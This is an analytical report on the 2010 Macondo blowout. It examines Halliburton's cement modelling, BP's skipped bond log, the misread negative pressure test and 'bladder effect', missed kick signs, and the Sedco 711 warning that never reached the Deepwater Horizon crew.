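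Cocales and several other BP engineers said they had not seen the severe gas flow warning in any report. The Chief Counsel's team concluded that BP's engineers had only skimmed the predictions, if they read them at all. But the layout of the report can't be the whole explanation. Gagliano talked to Walz about possible channels on the morning of 19 April, and Walz then talked to Guide, so both managers knew about the possible channels before Halliburton pumped the cement that evening.

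The model did have faults. Gagliano assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers, while BP used six at irregular intervals. He also used a reservoir pressure equivalent to 13.97 ppg, which, by the report's figures, put the pressure of the fluid column at 18,200 feet only 208 psi above that of the reservoir. With the lower pressures that investigators later used for the oil and gas layers, the margin would have been roughly 1,000 to 1,500 psi. The pressure error probably inflated the gas flow score, though it has no obvious bearing on the channels.

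BP was partly responsible for the errors in Halliburton's model, because it had not provided updated reservoir pressures or its final centralizer positions. The model was still the most accurate one of the job available at the time. BP had relied on a less accurate run on 14 April, when the result suited its plan.

Nobody knows whether the missing centralizers contributed to the blowout. Halliburton blamed their absence for the cement's failure but never gave the Chief Counsel's team a corrected model run. BP said their absence probably made no difference but offered little technical analysis. The oil likely flowed through the shoe track, which centralizers do not directly protect. But sound cement in the annulus would have kept the oil from reaching the shoe track, and using fewer centralizers made sound cement there less likely.

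### BP's earlier reasons to check

BP had reasons to check Halliburton's work more closely long before the April report. In 2007 it hired Cemtech Consulting to review a foamed cement job Halliburton had done on Na Kika, another BP project in the Gulf. Halliburton's first slurry design there had also been unstable. Cemtech thought the laboratory staff ran tests well but had little experience evaluating the data. It said their reports were often incomplete, lacked supporting data and were hard to evaluate. The Chief Counsel's team found no sign that BP had pressed Halliburton, or its own Gulf engineers, to fix these problems. The Macondo laboratory reports still came without a summary or a pass mark.

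On 8 March, BP's in-house cementing expert warned about foam cement and oil-based mud. He also advised pumping some plain cement ahead of the foam as a cap, and the final job included about five barrels of it. But the Macondo team never asked him to review the foam recipe, which he questioned as soon as he saw it after the blowout.

The slurry had also failed to perform properly when Halliburton cemented the 16-inch casing higher up in the same well. Halliburton blamed contamination. A BP engineer later called this a typical response from any cementing contractor, but BP does not seem to have questioned the recipe afterwards.

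BP's engineers had complained that Gagliano was not "cutting it" because he started important tests too late, and they had asked Halliburton to replace him. On 17 April Morel drafted another complaint. He wrote that he had asked for test results several times and that Gagliano had again waited until the last minute, which left too little time to adjust the slurry. The complaint was about compressive strength, a measure of how strong the cement becomes as it sets, and Morel did not ask for the foam stability result.

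Morel knew that foam stability was a risk. When he told Gagliano the same day that he preferred more retarder, he accepted "the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen". BP still let Halliburton pump the cement without seeing the result of the test meant to check for that danger. A BP representative later told the commission's lawyers, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests."

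On 20 April BP's engineers were still emailing about how to handle Gagliano while they waited for his replacement. They treated his lateness as a staffing problem and did not check his work more closely.

### Why full returns looked like success

"Full returns" means that as much fluid comes back to the rig as the crew pumps down, which shows that the well is not losing fluid into the rock. The early April losses had made further losses BP's main concern, and on 15 April Mark Hafle drew up a decision tree for checking the cement. Its first question was whether fluid had been lost during cementing. Under Morel's looser written plan, the job was a success if the crew saw even partial returns, or lift pressure, the rise in pump pressure as heavy cement starts to climb the annulus.

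Full returns cannot show whether the cement has channels of mud in it. Halliburton pumped about 60 barrels of cement, which would push about 60 barrels of mud up the well wherever the cement went. If the cement left mud on the narrow side of the annulus, it would rise above the planned height on the wide side, but the same volume of mud would return to the rig. Full returns also cannot show whether the foamed cement kept its bubbles.

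BP's engineers may have found full returns especially reassuring because they had worried about channels mainly as a cause of losses, and full returns meant there were none. Oil and gas could still follow a channel even without losses.

The other signs were weak too. Nathaniel Chaisson, Halliburton's engineer on the rig, estimated the lift pressure at 100 psi, and Morel reported 80. One industry expert called 100 psi "nearly unreadable". According to BP's own guidance, lift pressure is a poor indicator of cement height when the cement and mud have similar weights, as they did here. After the blowout, Morel said that the lower of the two plugs separating the cement from other fluids had landed nine barrels early, which may have meant that mud had mixed with the cement.

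At 5.45 a.m. on 20 April Chaisson emailed Gagliano that the job "went well" and attached a report that recorded full returns and a job pumped as planned. Morel sent BP a similar message and praised the Halliburton team. Chaisson later explained that the job had been successful "on the surface" and that he could not be sure it had sealed off the oil and gas, a distinction his report did not make.

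BP could have checked the annulus with a cement bond log. Technicians lower a tool that sends sound into the casing and records how the steel responds. Casing rings less where cement has bonded to it. BP had ordered this service from Schlumberger for about $128,000, and a team was waiting on the rig. BP had told the team that it would run the log only if the well lost returns. After the 7.30 a.m. call on 20 April, BP sent the team home, which saved about eight hours of rig time.

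The Chief Counsel's team acknowledged that most operators would have waited until the completion stage to run the cement evaluation log. The log works best once the cement is fully hard, which can take more than 48 hours. Waiting that long could have delayed BP by far more than eight hours, and the rig cost roughly $500,000 a day, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The logging tool also could not have examined the shoe track.

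BP still had good reason to run the cement log. Its guidance called for 1,000 feet of cement above the oil and gas layers if engineers only estimated where the cement ended, but 100 feet if they confirmed the height with a log. BP had planned about 500 feet above the highest layer, which was enough only with a log. The abandonment plan also made the bottom cement the only barrier inside the well while the crew replaced mud with seawater. A log could have revealed channels in the cement while BP still had time to repair them.

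### Halliburton's reply

Halliburton argued that the operator was responsible for evaluating the cement job. It stated on the cover of its 18 April report that anyone using the report did so at their own risk. In September 2010 Thomas Roth, the company's vice-president of cementing, said that BP had ignored "a number of red flags". He also pointed out that Halliburton did not have all the information about the well, as Oil & Gas Journal reported.

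BP knew the most about the well, and it withheld information that would have improved Halliburton's model. But Roth also said that channels were common in Gulf cement jobs and that the industry did not see them as a warning sign. If Halliburton's own specialists thought this, they had little reason to warn BP forcefully, and Gagliano's emails did not convey serious concern.

Gagliano was also present when BP discussed the criteria for running the bond log, but he did not point out that full returns cannot reveal channels. He later testified that he would have recommended a log because of the missing centralizers, but that Halliburton does not recommend bond logs and BP "never asked". BP had hired Halliburton for its cementing expertise, and Halliburton could have put a one-paragraph summary at the front of the report with very little effort.

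BP never told Transocean's crew that Halliburton had recommended more than six centralizers. Morel and others at BP had set aside another concern, unexpectedly low pumping pressure before the cement job, partly because the rig would pressure-test the cement later. When Transocean's crew ran that test on 20 April, they did not know how many doubts BP was relying on it to settle.

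## How was a failed pressure test accepted as a success, and why were later signs missed?

The negative pressure test on 20 April detected the failed cement. For about three hours, pressure kept returning to the drill pipe after the crew released it, because oil and gas were leaking into the well. BP's well site leaders and Transocean's drillers discussed this for more than an hour. But nobody had told them what the readings should be, and they accepted an explanation that every expert consulted by lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill later rejected.

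### What the test checks

The crew ran three tests on the well that day. In the early morning they checked the seal at the wellhead. Before noon they ran a positive pressure test, pumping extra fluid into the closed well and holding it at 2,700 psi for half an hour, and saw no pressure loss. Both tests passed, but neither checked the cement at the bottom. A plug above the shoe track kept the extra pressure away from it.

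In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches for anything leaking in. At Macondo, they planned to pump spacer and then seawater down the drill pipe, whose open end was at 8,367 feet, until all the spacer and the mud ahead of it had risen above the blowout preventer. They would then close the annular preventer, a rubber ring in the blowout preventer that seals around the drill pipe, so that the heavy mud in the riser would no longer press on the well below.

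Next, the crew would bleed off the pressure by opening a valve at the top of the drill pipe and letting fluid run out until the pressure fell to zero. After they close the valve, the pressure stays at zero if the well is sealed and climbs again if oil or gas is leaking in. The test imitates the well's condition after the rig leaves, but the crew can still reverse it by reopening the annular preventer, which lets the heavy mud press on the well again.

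### A test with no pass mark

The offshore regulator did not require negative pressure tests, and neither the industry nor the two companies had a standard procedure. One independent expert had to look up a description in an academic text. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), crews on the Deepwater Horizon alone had used at least six different procedures since August 2007.

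BP's engineers nearly left out the negative pressure test. Brian Morel's draft abandonment plan of 12 April did not mention it, and Ronnie Sepulvado, the regular well site leader, told him to add it. Bob Kaluza also omitted it when he briefed the crew, until Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's most senior manager on the rig, objected. Later versions of BP's plan specified when to run the test, but not how to run it, what pressures or volumes to expect, what counted as a pass, or what the crew should do if it failed. Kaluza later told BP's investigators, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails."

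The most detailed instructions came from Leo Lindner, an M-I SWACO mud engineer with only a general knowledge of negative tests. Kaluza and Morel each spoke to him on 20 April about how the rig had run earlier tests. Lindner then wrote down how much spacer and seawater to pump, but for the test itself he wrote little more than that the crew should conduct it. That afternoon Mark Hafle called Kaluza from Houston and got the impression that Kaluza was unclear about the procedure. They seem to have ended the call without resolving this.

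In a passage quoted in gCaptain's *How AUVs Are Used To Spot Oil Plumes After A Spill*, BP's investigators acknowledged that the test guidelines lacked detailed steps, expected bleed volumes and criteria for success or failure. The test therefore depended more heavily on the competence of the BP and Transocean leaders on the rig.

BP and Transocean each expected the other to supply the missing detail. The trade magazine JPT's *Macondo Contractor/Operator Gaps Identified by CSB* reports a talk on this by Mary Beth Mulcahy, a Chemical Safety Board investigator. BP described its procedure as a broad guideline and expected the crew to follow its usual practice from earlier wells. Transocean said BP was responsible for developing detailed plans and getting the regulator's approval.

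Transocean's policy required the company and its customer to write standing instructions for the driller together, which could have exposed the problem. In an advisory issued weeks before the blowout, Transocean said these instructions should highlight any well where the fluid was too light to hold back the reservoir and only one barrier remained. Mulcahy found no evidence that the Deepwater Horizon used such instructions. BP's forward plan of 16 April contained no instructions for a negative test, and BP never sent a corrected plan.

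BP's engineering managers said afterwards that Transocean's crew knew how to run the test. This assumption had some basis, because the crew had run negative tests on earlier wells. But Transocean acknowledged that it did not train its crews to conduct or interpret these tests and that they learned on the job. Experience of successful tests may not have helped much either. Donald Vidrine, BP's night-shift well site leader, recalled taking part in about 50 and did not know of any that had failed.

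### An untried spacer

BP made its spacer from leftover lost circulation material, a thick fluid designed to plug cracks in rock. M-I SWACO had mixed two batches in case the well lost mud again. BP would have had to pay to dispose of the unused batches onshore as hazardous waste. BP and M-I SWACO reasoned that once the material had been through the well, an exemption for drilling fluids would let the crew dump it in the sea. The Chief Counsel's team found no operational reason for using it as spacer.

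The crew pumped 454 barrels of spacer, apparently including about 30 barrels of fresh water, although about 200 barrels is usually enough. The team found no evidence that anyone in the industry had ever used or tested this mixture as a spacer. M-I SWACO warned BP before the test that the material could "set up", or congeal, in narrow parts of the tools on the drill pipe. BP did not do a risk analysis. Notes of Kaluza's interview suggest he did not realise that the spacer could interfere with the test.

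The spacer was also heavy, at 16 ppg. Seawater at about 8.6 ppg had to push it up the well from below, and some of the spacer probably sank back through the seawater.

Lindner also overestimated how much fluid the rig's pumps moved. He assumed 0.126 barrels per stroke, or 96.1% of their theoretical output, which was the customary figure on that rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put the actual efficiency at about 90%. If the crew counted strokes for 805 barrels, as the data indicates, they pumped about 50 barrels less than that.

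BP's investigators calculated that the spacer had cleared the blowout preventer by only 12 feet. Transocean calculated that about 100 barrels of spacer remained below the preventer. The first pressure reading of the test fits Transocean's calculation better.

### Pressure that kept coming back

The table is based on the readings that the Chief Counsel's team reported. The kill line is a separate pipe from the rig to the blowout preventer.

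| Time, p.m. | What the crew did | Reading | What a properly prepared, sealed well would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.53 | Closed the annular preventer | Drill pipe 2,325 psi | About 1,610 psi |
| 4.55 | Bled the drill pipe to 1,250 psi, then opened the kill line | Drill pipe 1,400 psi, kill line 645 psi | 1,250 psi on both |
| 4.58 | Tried to bleed the drill pipe to zero, but got no lower than 260 psi | Rebuilt to 1,262 psi | Zero |
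| 5.26 | Bled the drill pipe to zero | Rebuilt to 773 psi | Zero |
| 5.53 | Bled the drill pipe down through the kill line | Rebuilt to 1,400 psi | Zero |
| From 6.40 | Bled the kill line to zero and watched it | Kill line zero, drill pipe still 1,400 psi | Zero on both |

Someone could have calculated the first expected reading in advance. Heavy fluid outside the drill pipe pushes up on the lighter seawater inside it, and the pressure at the top of the pipe is the difference in weight between the two columns. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board worked it out from 3,746 feet of 14.2 ppg mud, 1,255 feet of spacer and 5,001 feet of 8.55 ppg seawater:

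2,766 + 1,044 − 2,223 = 1,587 psi

The actual reading was more than 700 psi higher. Each foot of spacer that replaces seawater adds 0.052 × (16 − 8.6), or about 0.385 psi, so the excess corresponds to roughly 1,850 feet of spacer below the blowout preventer. John Smith, an independent expert, estimated at least 1,830 feet. The next readings are consistent with this, because the 755 psi gap between the drill pipe and the kill line corresponds to about 1,960 feet.

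Nobody in the drillers' cabin appears to have calculated what the pressure should have been. Kaluza was in his office working on the cement plug and probably missed these readings. The crew could have opened the annular preventer, pumped more seawater to clear the spacer and started again.

At about 5.10 p.m. the crew noticed that the fluid level in the riser was falling. Around this time, visiting BP and Transocean executives came through the cabin. One of them, Transocean's Daun Winslow, saw that the drilling team was confused and asked Harrell and the senior toolpusher, Randy Ezell, to stay and help. Harrell told the crew to squeeze the annular preventer tighter, and they topped up the riser with mud. The level then held steady.

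The falling fluid level gave the crew a plausible explanation for the odd pressures, since fluid leaking down past the rubber ring would raise the pressure below it. Such leaks are common. But the leak had probably also let more spacer into the well, and the crew again did not clear it out.

When the crew bled the drill pipe again, about 15 barrels came out, although a sealed well should have released three to five. The pressure then rose to 773 psi, and would probably have gone higher if they had not started bleeding it again. The leak past the annular preventer could no longer explain this. Kaluza then had the crew bleed the pressure through the kill line. Witnesses' estimates of the volume released ranged from three to 15 barrels. Over the next 30 to 40 minutes, the drill pipe pressure climbed to 1,400 psi.

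A pressure of 1,400 psi is about what an unsealed reservoir would produce, and it is near the top of the 1,000 to 1,450 psi shortfall estimated earlier. BP's investigators also found that 1,400 psi best matched a leak from one layer, the M56A sand, through both the cement outside the casing and the shoe track.

### The "bladder effect"

During the shift change at about 6 p.m., Kaluza and Vidrine discussed the 1,400 psi reading with toolpusher Jason Anderson, driller Dewey Revette and assistant driller Stephen Curtis in the drillers' cabin. Lee Lambert, a BP well site leader in training, was also there. According to the BP witnesses, Anderson said he had often seen this and called it a "bladder effect". On this theory, the heavy fluid in the riser pushed down on the rubber ring, which squeezed the fluid below it and caused the pressure on the drill pipe.

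The experts who spoke to the Chief Counsel's team said no such effect exists. Even if it did, bleeding the well would have got rid of the pressure. A squeezed seal can push out only a limited amount of fluid, but a leaking reservoir can keep refilling the well.

The evidence about who proposed the theory is one-sided. Kaluza and Vidrine would not speak to the commission's investigators, so their accounts come from notes taken by BP's investigators. Lambert testified in public. Anderson, Revette and Curtis died. Ezell said he had left the cabin before the pressure reached 1,400 psi, although several witnesses placed him there for part of the discussion.

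Transocean challenged the BP accounts, and had reason to, because the people who gave them blamed the mistake on a dead Transocean employee and their own conduct was in question. The Chief Counsel's team replied that the three accounts agree and that it had no testimony or document contradicting them. But the three were colleagues at BP, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses would be.

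Kaluza's later behaviour makes it less likely that BP's staff invented the bladder-effect theory afterwards. He emailed BP's management after the blowout to suggest the effect as part of the explanation, and a week after the accident he was still calling the test results "rock solid". Someone making up a story to shift the blame would have had little reason to defend its bad physics. This supports the claim that the group discussed the theory, but doesn't show who raised it first or how firmly Anderson believed it.

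The BP witnesses' accounts do not excuse BP, because the well site leader normally makes the final decision on the test. Vidrine questioned the 1,400 psi for so long that, by his account, the crew found it "humorous", but he and Kaluza still deferred to Anderson. Lambert also asked about the theory and accepted the answer, but after the blowout he agreed that it made no sense.

Transocean argued that its drillers were tradesmen who could not be expected to interpret such complex results. The Chief Counsel's team found this inconsistent with what Transocean expected of drillers elsewhere. In a negative test, the crew makes the well light enough for fluid to enter and watches for whether it does, and recognising a kick was already part of their job.

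The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned against judging the crew with hindsight. The crew had been told the cement job went well, the positive test had passed, and they had already found and fixed one leak. Anderson's appraisal described him as a recognised leader on the rig. The board concluded that the group showed confirmation bias, giving more weight to evidence that fitted what they already believed. That bias helps explain the decision, but the crew did not need hindsight to see the 1,400 psi, which was on the gauge throughout the discussion. An explanation that made the pressure seem harmless was not enough reason to remove more mud.

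### Why the kill line read zero

Vidrine wanted another test, this time on the kill line. BP's permit named that line, but Vidrine was probably also worried about the drill pipe. Ezell testified that Vidrine was unhappy with the first result. The crew topped up the kill line with seawater and bled its pressure to zero, and less than a barrel came out. From about 7.15 p.m. they watched the line for 30 minutes and saw no flow and no rise in pressure.

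On its own, this would have been a pass. But the kill line and the drill pipe were open to the same well, so they should have shown nearly the same pressure if both contained only seawater and nothing blocked them.

Misplaced spacer is one possible reason for the mismatch. By the same arithmetic as before, the height of 16 ppg spacer needed to offset the drill pipe pressure is:

1,400 ÷ 0.385 ≈ 3,600 feet

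About 3,600 feet of spacer in a kill line otherwise full of seawater would therefore be heavy enough to keep the line at zero pressure while the drill pipe read 1,400 psi. This is only a hypothesis. The kill line was long enough, at about 5,000 feet, but 3,600 feet of it would hold about 70 barrels by M-I SWACO's figures. Witnesses thought that at most 15 barrels had come out of the line during the previous bleed, so it is hard to see how that much spacer could have got in.

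Spacer in the well between the end of the drill pipe and the blowout preventer would have had the same effect as spacer in the kill line, and about 1,850 feet of it was probably there before the annular preventer leaked. The spacer could also have thickened or clogged in the kill line, as M-I SWACO had warned it might in narrow parts of the drill pipe tools. Smith thought a blockage needed to hold back only 100 to 200 psi to stop the flow.

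Investigators and company staff suggested other causes for the zero pressure on the kill line. BP suggested that someone might have left a valve closed, but the valve must have been open minutes earlier, when the crew bled the well through the line. Transocean suggested leftover mud, which Smith thought was inconsistent with the recorded volumes and pressures. Guide and Morel suggested frozen gas hydrates, but there is no evidence of them. Whatever the cause, the zero on the kill line did not explain the pressure on the drill pipe. The group accepted the test as a pass, and at 8.02 p.m. the crew began pumping seawater to clear the mud from the riser.

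### What Vidrine told Houston

Vidrine and Hafle spoke by telephone at about 8.52 p.m., roughly an hour after the test ended. The Chief Counsel's report gives conflicting accounts of who made the call. Its chapter on the test says Hafle called to see how the work was going, but its chapter on detecting kicks says Vidrine called to ask how to test the upper cement plug.

When Hafle asked whether everything was OK, Vidrine told him that the rig had resolved some problems with the negative test. Notes from BP's internal interviews suggest Vidrine may have called the test "squirrelly" and said that the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe did not matter because they would have seen a kick. If Hafle heard that figure, he apparently told Vidrine to check the line-up, meaning which pipes and valves were open. In other accounts, Vidrine never mentioned the drill pipe pressure.

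Hafle had the rig's data on his screen and could have checked the pressures recorded during the test. There is no sign that he did, or that anyone at BP onshore discussed the test further. According to BP's modelling, at 8.52, the same minute as the call, the fluid in the well became too light to hold back the reservoir.

Kaluza may have called John Guide earlier, after the first test. A Transocean subsea engineer testified that he did, but Guide denied it. Telephone records show that Guide called the rig several times during the test, for under five minutes each time. Guide said he was asking about the executives' visit and never spoke to the well site leaders.

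Neither company required the people on the rig to report the test result to shore. Guide said he would have expected a call about such readings, and Morel said that under BP's decision tree they were to contact Guide if the test failed. They thought it had passed, so that rule did not prompt a call. They had called Houston the day before about trouble with a valve in the casing, so they did ask for help when they recognised a problem.

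### Who could see the data

Transocean's Hitec system and a separate one belonging to Sperry Drilling, a BP contractor, displayed measurements on the rig. Sperry took many of its readings from Transocean's sensors but used its own to measure gas and the flow of fluid out of the well.

| Information | On the rig | Onshore, live |
|---|---|---|
| Sperry's data, including pump rates, tank volumes, pressures, flow and gas | BP's well site leaders, Transocean's drillers and supervisors, Sperry's mudloggers | BP; its partners Anadarko and MOEX; Sperry |
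| Transocean's Hitec data, including a separate flow sensor | The same groups | Nobody |
| Video of the rig floor and the returning fluid | The same groups | Nobody |

Transocean received none of this data onshore. BP and its partners seem to have used the Sperry feed to study the rock, and Sperry's onshore staff used it for customer support and quality control. The Chief Counsel's team found no sign that anyone onshore watched it for kicks. BP was planning a system to analyse data onshore and send advice to its rigs, but the first trial wasn't due until late 2010. The system was also meant for drilling rather than the work that follows.

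Joseph Keith, the Sperry mudlogger on duty, could see the same pressures as the drillers, but he sat one flight of stairs away. He had 12 screens, no control over the equipment and no automatic notice when the crew changed tanks. He neither understood nor relied on the readings from the Hitec flow sensor.

### How the work hid the flow

Rising tank volume is a clear sign of a kick only when the crew pumps from a set of tanks and returns the fluid to the same ones. On the evening of 20 April, the crew instead pumped seawater straight from the ocean while the returning mud filled the tanks, so the total rose anyway. To find any extra fluid, someone had to work out:

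unexplained gain = volume returned − (pump strokes × volume per stroke)

There is no evidence that anyone did this, although the crew normally did.

The crew also kept moving mud between tanks. At 8.34 p.m. they sent the returning mud to a different tank, emptied the sand traps into the tanks they had been using, and started filling the trip tank, a small tank for measuring changes in volume. Fluid going to the trip tank bypassed the flow sensor, so the flow reading became too low. Nobody told Keith about the change of tanks. When he noticed the volume rising in the old ones, which could have meant a kick, he rang Lindner, who correctly explained that the extra fluid came from the sand traps.

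Keith's colleague Cathleenia Willis had raised a similar problem that morning. She told a Transocean assistant driller, Donald Clark, that pumping mud to a supply boat would make it harder for her to monitor the tanks. He said he would deal with it but never got back to her. Keith later said he had worried about the number of simultaneous activities, but he had not told anyone.

Just before 9 p.m. he told Curtis he was taking a break, and was away for about ten minutes. At 8.59 the crew slowed the pumps and began emptying the trip tanks past the flow sensor. Slowing the pumps should have lowered the flow reading, but the fluid from the tanks raised it, which may have hidden the start of the kick.

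The drill pipe pressure still showed something wrong. It had been falling steadily as seawater replaced heavier fluid, but at 9.01 it began to rise, and by 9.08 it was up about 100 psi. The rise would have looked slight on Sperry's small trend lines, and BP turned and enlarged the chart in its presentations after the blowout to make it readable. The rise would have been clearer in the numerical readings, and someone should have investigated it. Keith checked the record of the minutes he had missed and saw nothing wrong.

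### From the sheen test to the explosion

At 9.08 the crew stopped the pumps for a sheen test, which checks whether the returning fluid leaves an oily film on water. If it does not, the crew can discharge the spacer into the sea. After the pumps stopped, fluid kept flowing from the well for about a minute longer than usual. Keith looked at the camera view and saw no flow. He may have taken what he saw for normal drainage or looked too briefly. The flow may also have been too small to see, or the crew may already have sent it down another route.

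By 9.10 the returning fluid was going overboard, bypassing the tanks, the gas sensors, Sperry's flow sensor and the camera. Transocean's own flow sensor was still in the path, but either it malfunctioned or nobody acted on its readings, and its data was lost when the rig sank. Someone could have gone to look at the flow directly, but apparently nobody did.

With the pumps off, the drill pipe pressure should have stayed constant. Between 9.08 and 9.14 it rose by about 250 psi, and again nobody seems to have noticed. After the sheen test passed, Vidrine told the crew to resume pumping and went to his office to do paperwork.

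The crew restarted the pumps in stages. When Keith asked why they were not running them at full rate, Curtis told him only that this was how they were doing it this time. Shortly after 9.17, a relief valve on one pump blew, probably because the crew had started it against a closed valve on the kill line. Revette sent several people, including Clark, to repair it. When Ezell rang at about 9.20, Anderson told him the work was going fine.

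By 9.27, with the kill line open again, its gauge read about 800 psi while the drill pipe's read about 2,500. Revette and Anderson noticed the difference and stopped the pumps at 9.30 to investigate. Over the next five minutes the drill-pipe pressure rose by about 550 psi. They had a crew member bleed it down, but it jumped by about 600 psi when he closed the valve at 9.38.

Revette and Anderson had seen similar readings during the negative test, when pressure kept returning after they released it. Because they thought that test had passed, they may have stopped treating a kick as a realistic possibility. Investigators concluded that the same thing had happened to the crew of another Transocean rig, the Sedco 711, in a North Sea incident four months earlier. A Transocean investigator later called the readings a "confusing signal" that took months to explain. But Revette and Anderson did not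 need a full explanation to check for flow or close the well, and oil and gas had not yet reached the riser when they stopped the pumps.

They don't seem to have made that check, and they did not tell Keith, Ezell, Harrell or Vidrine about the readings. Transocean said that during the negative test its crew relied on BP to make the final assessment of odd pressures, but when odd pressures returned, the crew did not ask BP's well site leader about them.

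Mud reached the rig floor at about 9.40, and Anderson activated the annular preventer at about 9.41. By then gas was in the riser, above the valves. Anderson called Vidrine, and Curtis called Ezell to say the well had blown out. When the first explosion came at 9.49, Harrell was in the shower and did not know anything was wrong. Keith was still in the mudlogger's cabin, and nobody had told him about the pressures Revette and Anderson had been trying to explain.

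## Which warnings from earlier incidents failed to reach the crew?

Four months before the blowout, the crew of another Transocean rig trusted a pressure test, replaced mud with seawater and nearly lost control of their well. Transocean wrote up the lesson and posted it on a system open to all its rigs, but there is no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon read it. The Deepwater Horizon's crew certainly knew about a second warning, because on 8 March they had taken about half an hour to notice that the Macondo well was flowing.

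### The Sedco 711, 23 December 2009

The Sedco 711 was a floating Transocean rig working for Shell on the Bardolino field in the central North Sea. Its crew was completing a well, or fitting it out for production. A single mechanical device, a formation isolation valve, shut off the reservoir. According to Offshore Engineer's *Sedco 711*, the valve passed a test with pressure from above and then an inflow test, also called a negative pressure test.

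The crew then pumped seawater into the well to clear out the mud. This left the well underbalanced (the fluid in it was too light to hold back the reservoir), and the valve failed. Earlier work had dislodged or damaged the valve, according to a nine-page Transocean review described in *A near miss for the North Sea oil industry* (Feilden, 2010).

The crew had sent the returning mud to reserve tanks they were not monitoring, so they could not easily see that more mud was coming out than going in. A mudlogger reported an increase, but the driller attributed it to something other than a leaking well. The flow kept rising, but the mudlogger did not raise it again with the driller, the toolpusher or Shell's supervisor.

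Mud then shot up through the rig floor, followed by gas. Fox News, citing Transocean documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal, reported that some workers ran for the lifeboats. The crew stopped the pumps, closed the annular preventer and then closed a set of pipe rams, which seal around the drill pipe. The rig did not have enough heavy mud to pump back into the well, so the crew relied on the blowout preventer, which held. The gas did not ignite and nobody was hurt. About three barrels of drilling fluid went into the sea. Transocean lost 11 days and more than £5 million, according to lawyers for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives a similar figure in euros.

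Shell's investigators finished their report on 26 January 2010, five days before the Deepwater Horizon arrived at Macondo. They found that people onshore and offshore believed the valve could not fail once it had passed its test. When clear signs of trouble appeared, the crew looked for explanations at the surface. Transocean found that the well plan did not mention that the well would become underbalanced, and had no chart of the pressures to expect at each stage.

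### How similar was it to Macondo?

| | Sedco 711 | Macondo |
|---|---|---|
| Work under way | Completing a well | Temporarily abandoning a well |
| Barrier at the bottom | Mechanical valve | Cement |
| Negative pressure test | Passed, and the valve failed later | Failed, but the rig's leaders accepted it as a pass |
| Returning mud | Went to tanks outside the monitored set | Went to several tanks, then overboard |
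| Odd readings | Driller blamed other causes | The group accepted the "bladder effect"; later readings puzzled the drillers |
| Closing the blowout preventer | After gas had passed it | After gas had passed it |
| Outcome | Preventer sealed the well, no fire | Explosion, 11 deaths, 87 days of oil flow |

Transocean said the North Sea incident was irrelevant to Macondo because it happened during a completion, in a different sea, and involved a different kind of barrier. The Chief Counsel's team called these differences cosmetic. The team was right about the physics, because an underbalanced well flows when its only barrier fails, whether that barrier is a valve or cement.

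The difference in the test results matters more, because Macondo's cement was already leaking during the test. The lesson that a tested barrier can still fail applies best to the last hour and a half at Macondo, when the drillers apparently no longer suspected the cement. It would not have helped anyone interpret the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe. Shell's other finding, about looking for surface explanations, is much more relevant to the discussion of the bladder effect.

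### Where Transocean sent the lesson

Transocean passed on the lesson in three documents.

| Document, 2010 | Content | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation, March | Tested barriers can fail; the well control manual does not adequately cover this kind of displacement | Toolpushers in the North Sea, on a conference call |
| Advisory, 5 April | Changes to the completions section of the manual | A document system open to the whole fleet; the general manager for North America, by email |
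| Advisory, 14 April | The incident, its causes, its cost and the signs the crew had missed | The North Sea fleet |

Accounts conflict on whether the 5 April advisory reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Fox News reported that the crew had been warned in a "sternly worded memo" of that date. In December 2010 Transocean told a committee of British MPs that it had issued the advisory to all its installations. But the National Commission reported that, according to Transocean, neither the presentation nor the advisory had reached the crew.

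The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Transocean's general manager for North America was responsible for forwarding the emailed advisory to the Gulf rigs. He was on holiday when it arrived and later said he never saw it. A colleague was covering for him, but a review of both email accounts showed that neither man had forwarded it. The document system notified only employees who had subscribed to alerts, so others had to search for an advisory they did not know existed.

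Transocean's statement to the MPs is therefore true only if "issued" means that the company posted the advisory where every rig could find it. Fox News correctly reported that Transocean wrote the warning, but the evidence is against its claim that the crew received it. Fox News may also have confused the two advisories, because it described the 5 April memo as ten pages long, while the Chief Counsel's team described the advisory posted to the whole fleet as the shorter one.

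Accounts of the conference calls also conflict. Fox News reported that Transocean executives held calls with managers across nearly 150 rigs, but the Chief Counsel's team found that the March call involved only toolpushers in the North Sea. The team found no evidence that anyone working on or with the Deepwater Horizon knew about the incident before the blowout. The drillers on duty died, so no one can rule out that one of them had seen the advisory. But Transocean stood to benefit from showing that it had warned its crew, so its admission that the advisory did not reach them is strong evidence.

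The Gulf almost didn't get an advisory. At the end of March, Transocean's well operations manager there wrote that he was "still on the fence" about whether one was needed. He thought the manual already covered underbalanced wells, though the North Sea presentation that month had concluded that it didn't. His North Sea colleagues replied that Shell expected a change to the manual and would ask what Transocean was doing on the other rigs working for Shell. Shell's pressure helped produce the 5 April advisory. BP could not apply the same pressure because Transocean had not told it about the incident.

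Transocean's regional units largely decided for themselves how to carry out company policy, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board saw as one reason the two advisories differed so much. The 5 April version, the only one meant for the Gulf, described the incident simply as a "well control event" and covered changes to the manual. The North Sea version also covered misplaced trust in tested barriers, work that hides changes in tank volume, and explaining away odd readings. Its title was "Loss of Well Control During Upper Completion", and Transocean's operations manager for the Gulf later admitted that drilling staff might not read an advisory with that title.

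Other companies could not easily have learned of the incident either. Shell reported it to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which wrote to Shell about its duties and was satisfied with the corrective actions. According to Offshore Engineer, neither published details, and the incident seems to have become public only in August 2010, through the American press. Feilden reported that the MPs still did not know about it when Transocean's North Sea managing director appeared before them in September 2010. Transocean told Feilden that it investigated such events fully and used the findings to improve safety "across the fleet".

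### Would the advisory have helped?

*Macondo and the Presidential Commission*, by Fitzsimmons, quotes the National Commission's view that events might have gone very differently if the crew had known about the Sedco 711 incident and trained on its lessons. Transocean disagreed, arguing that the advisory only restated good practice that the crew already knew.

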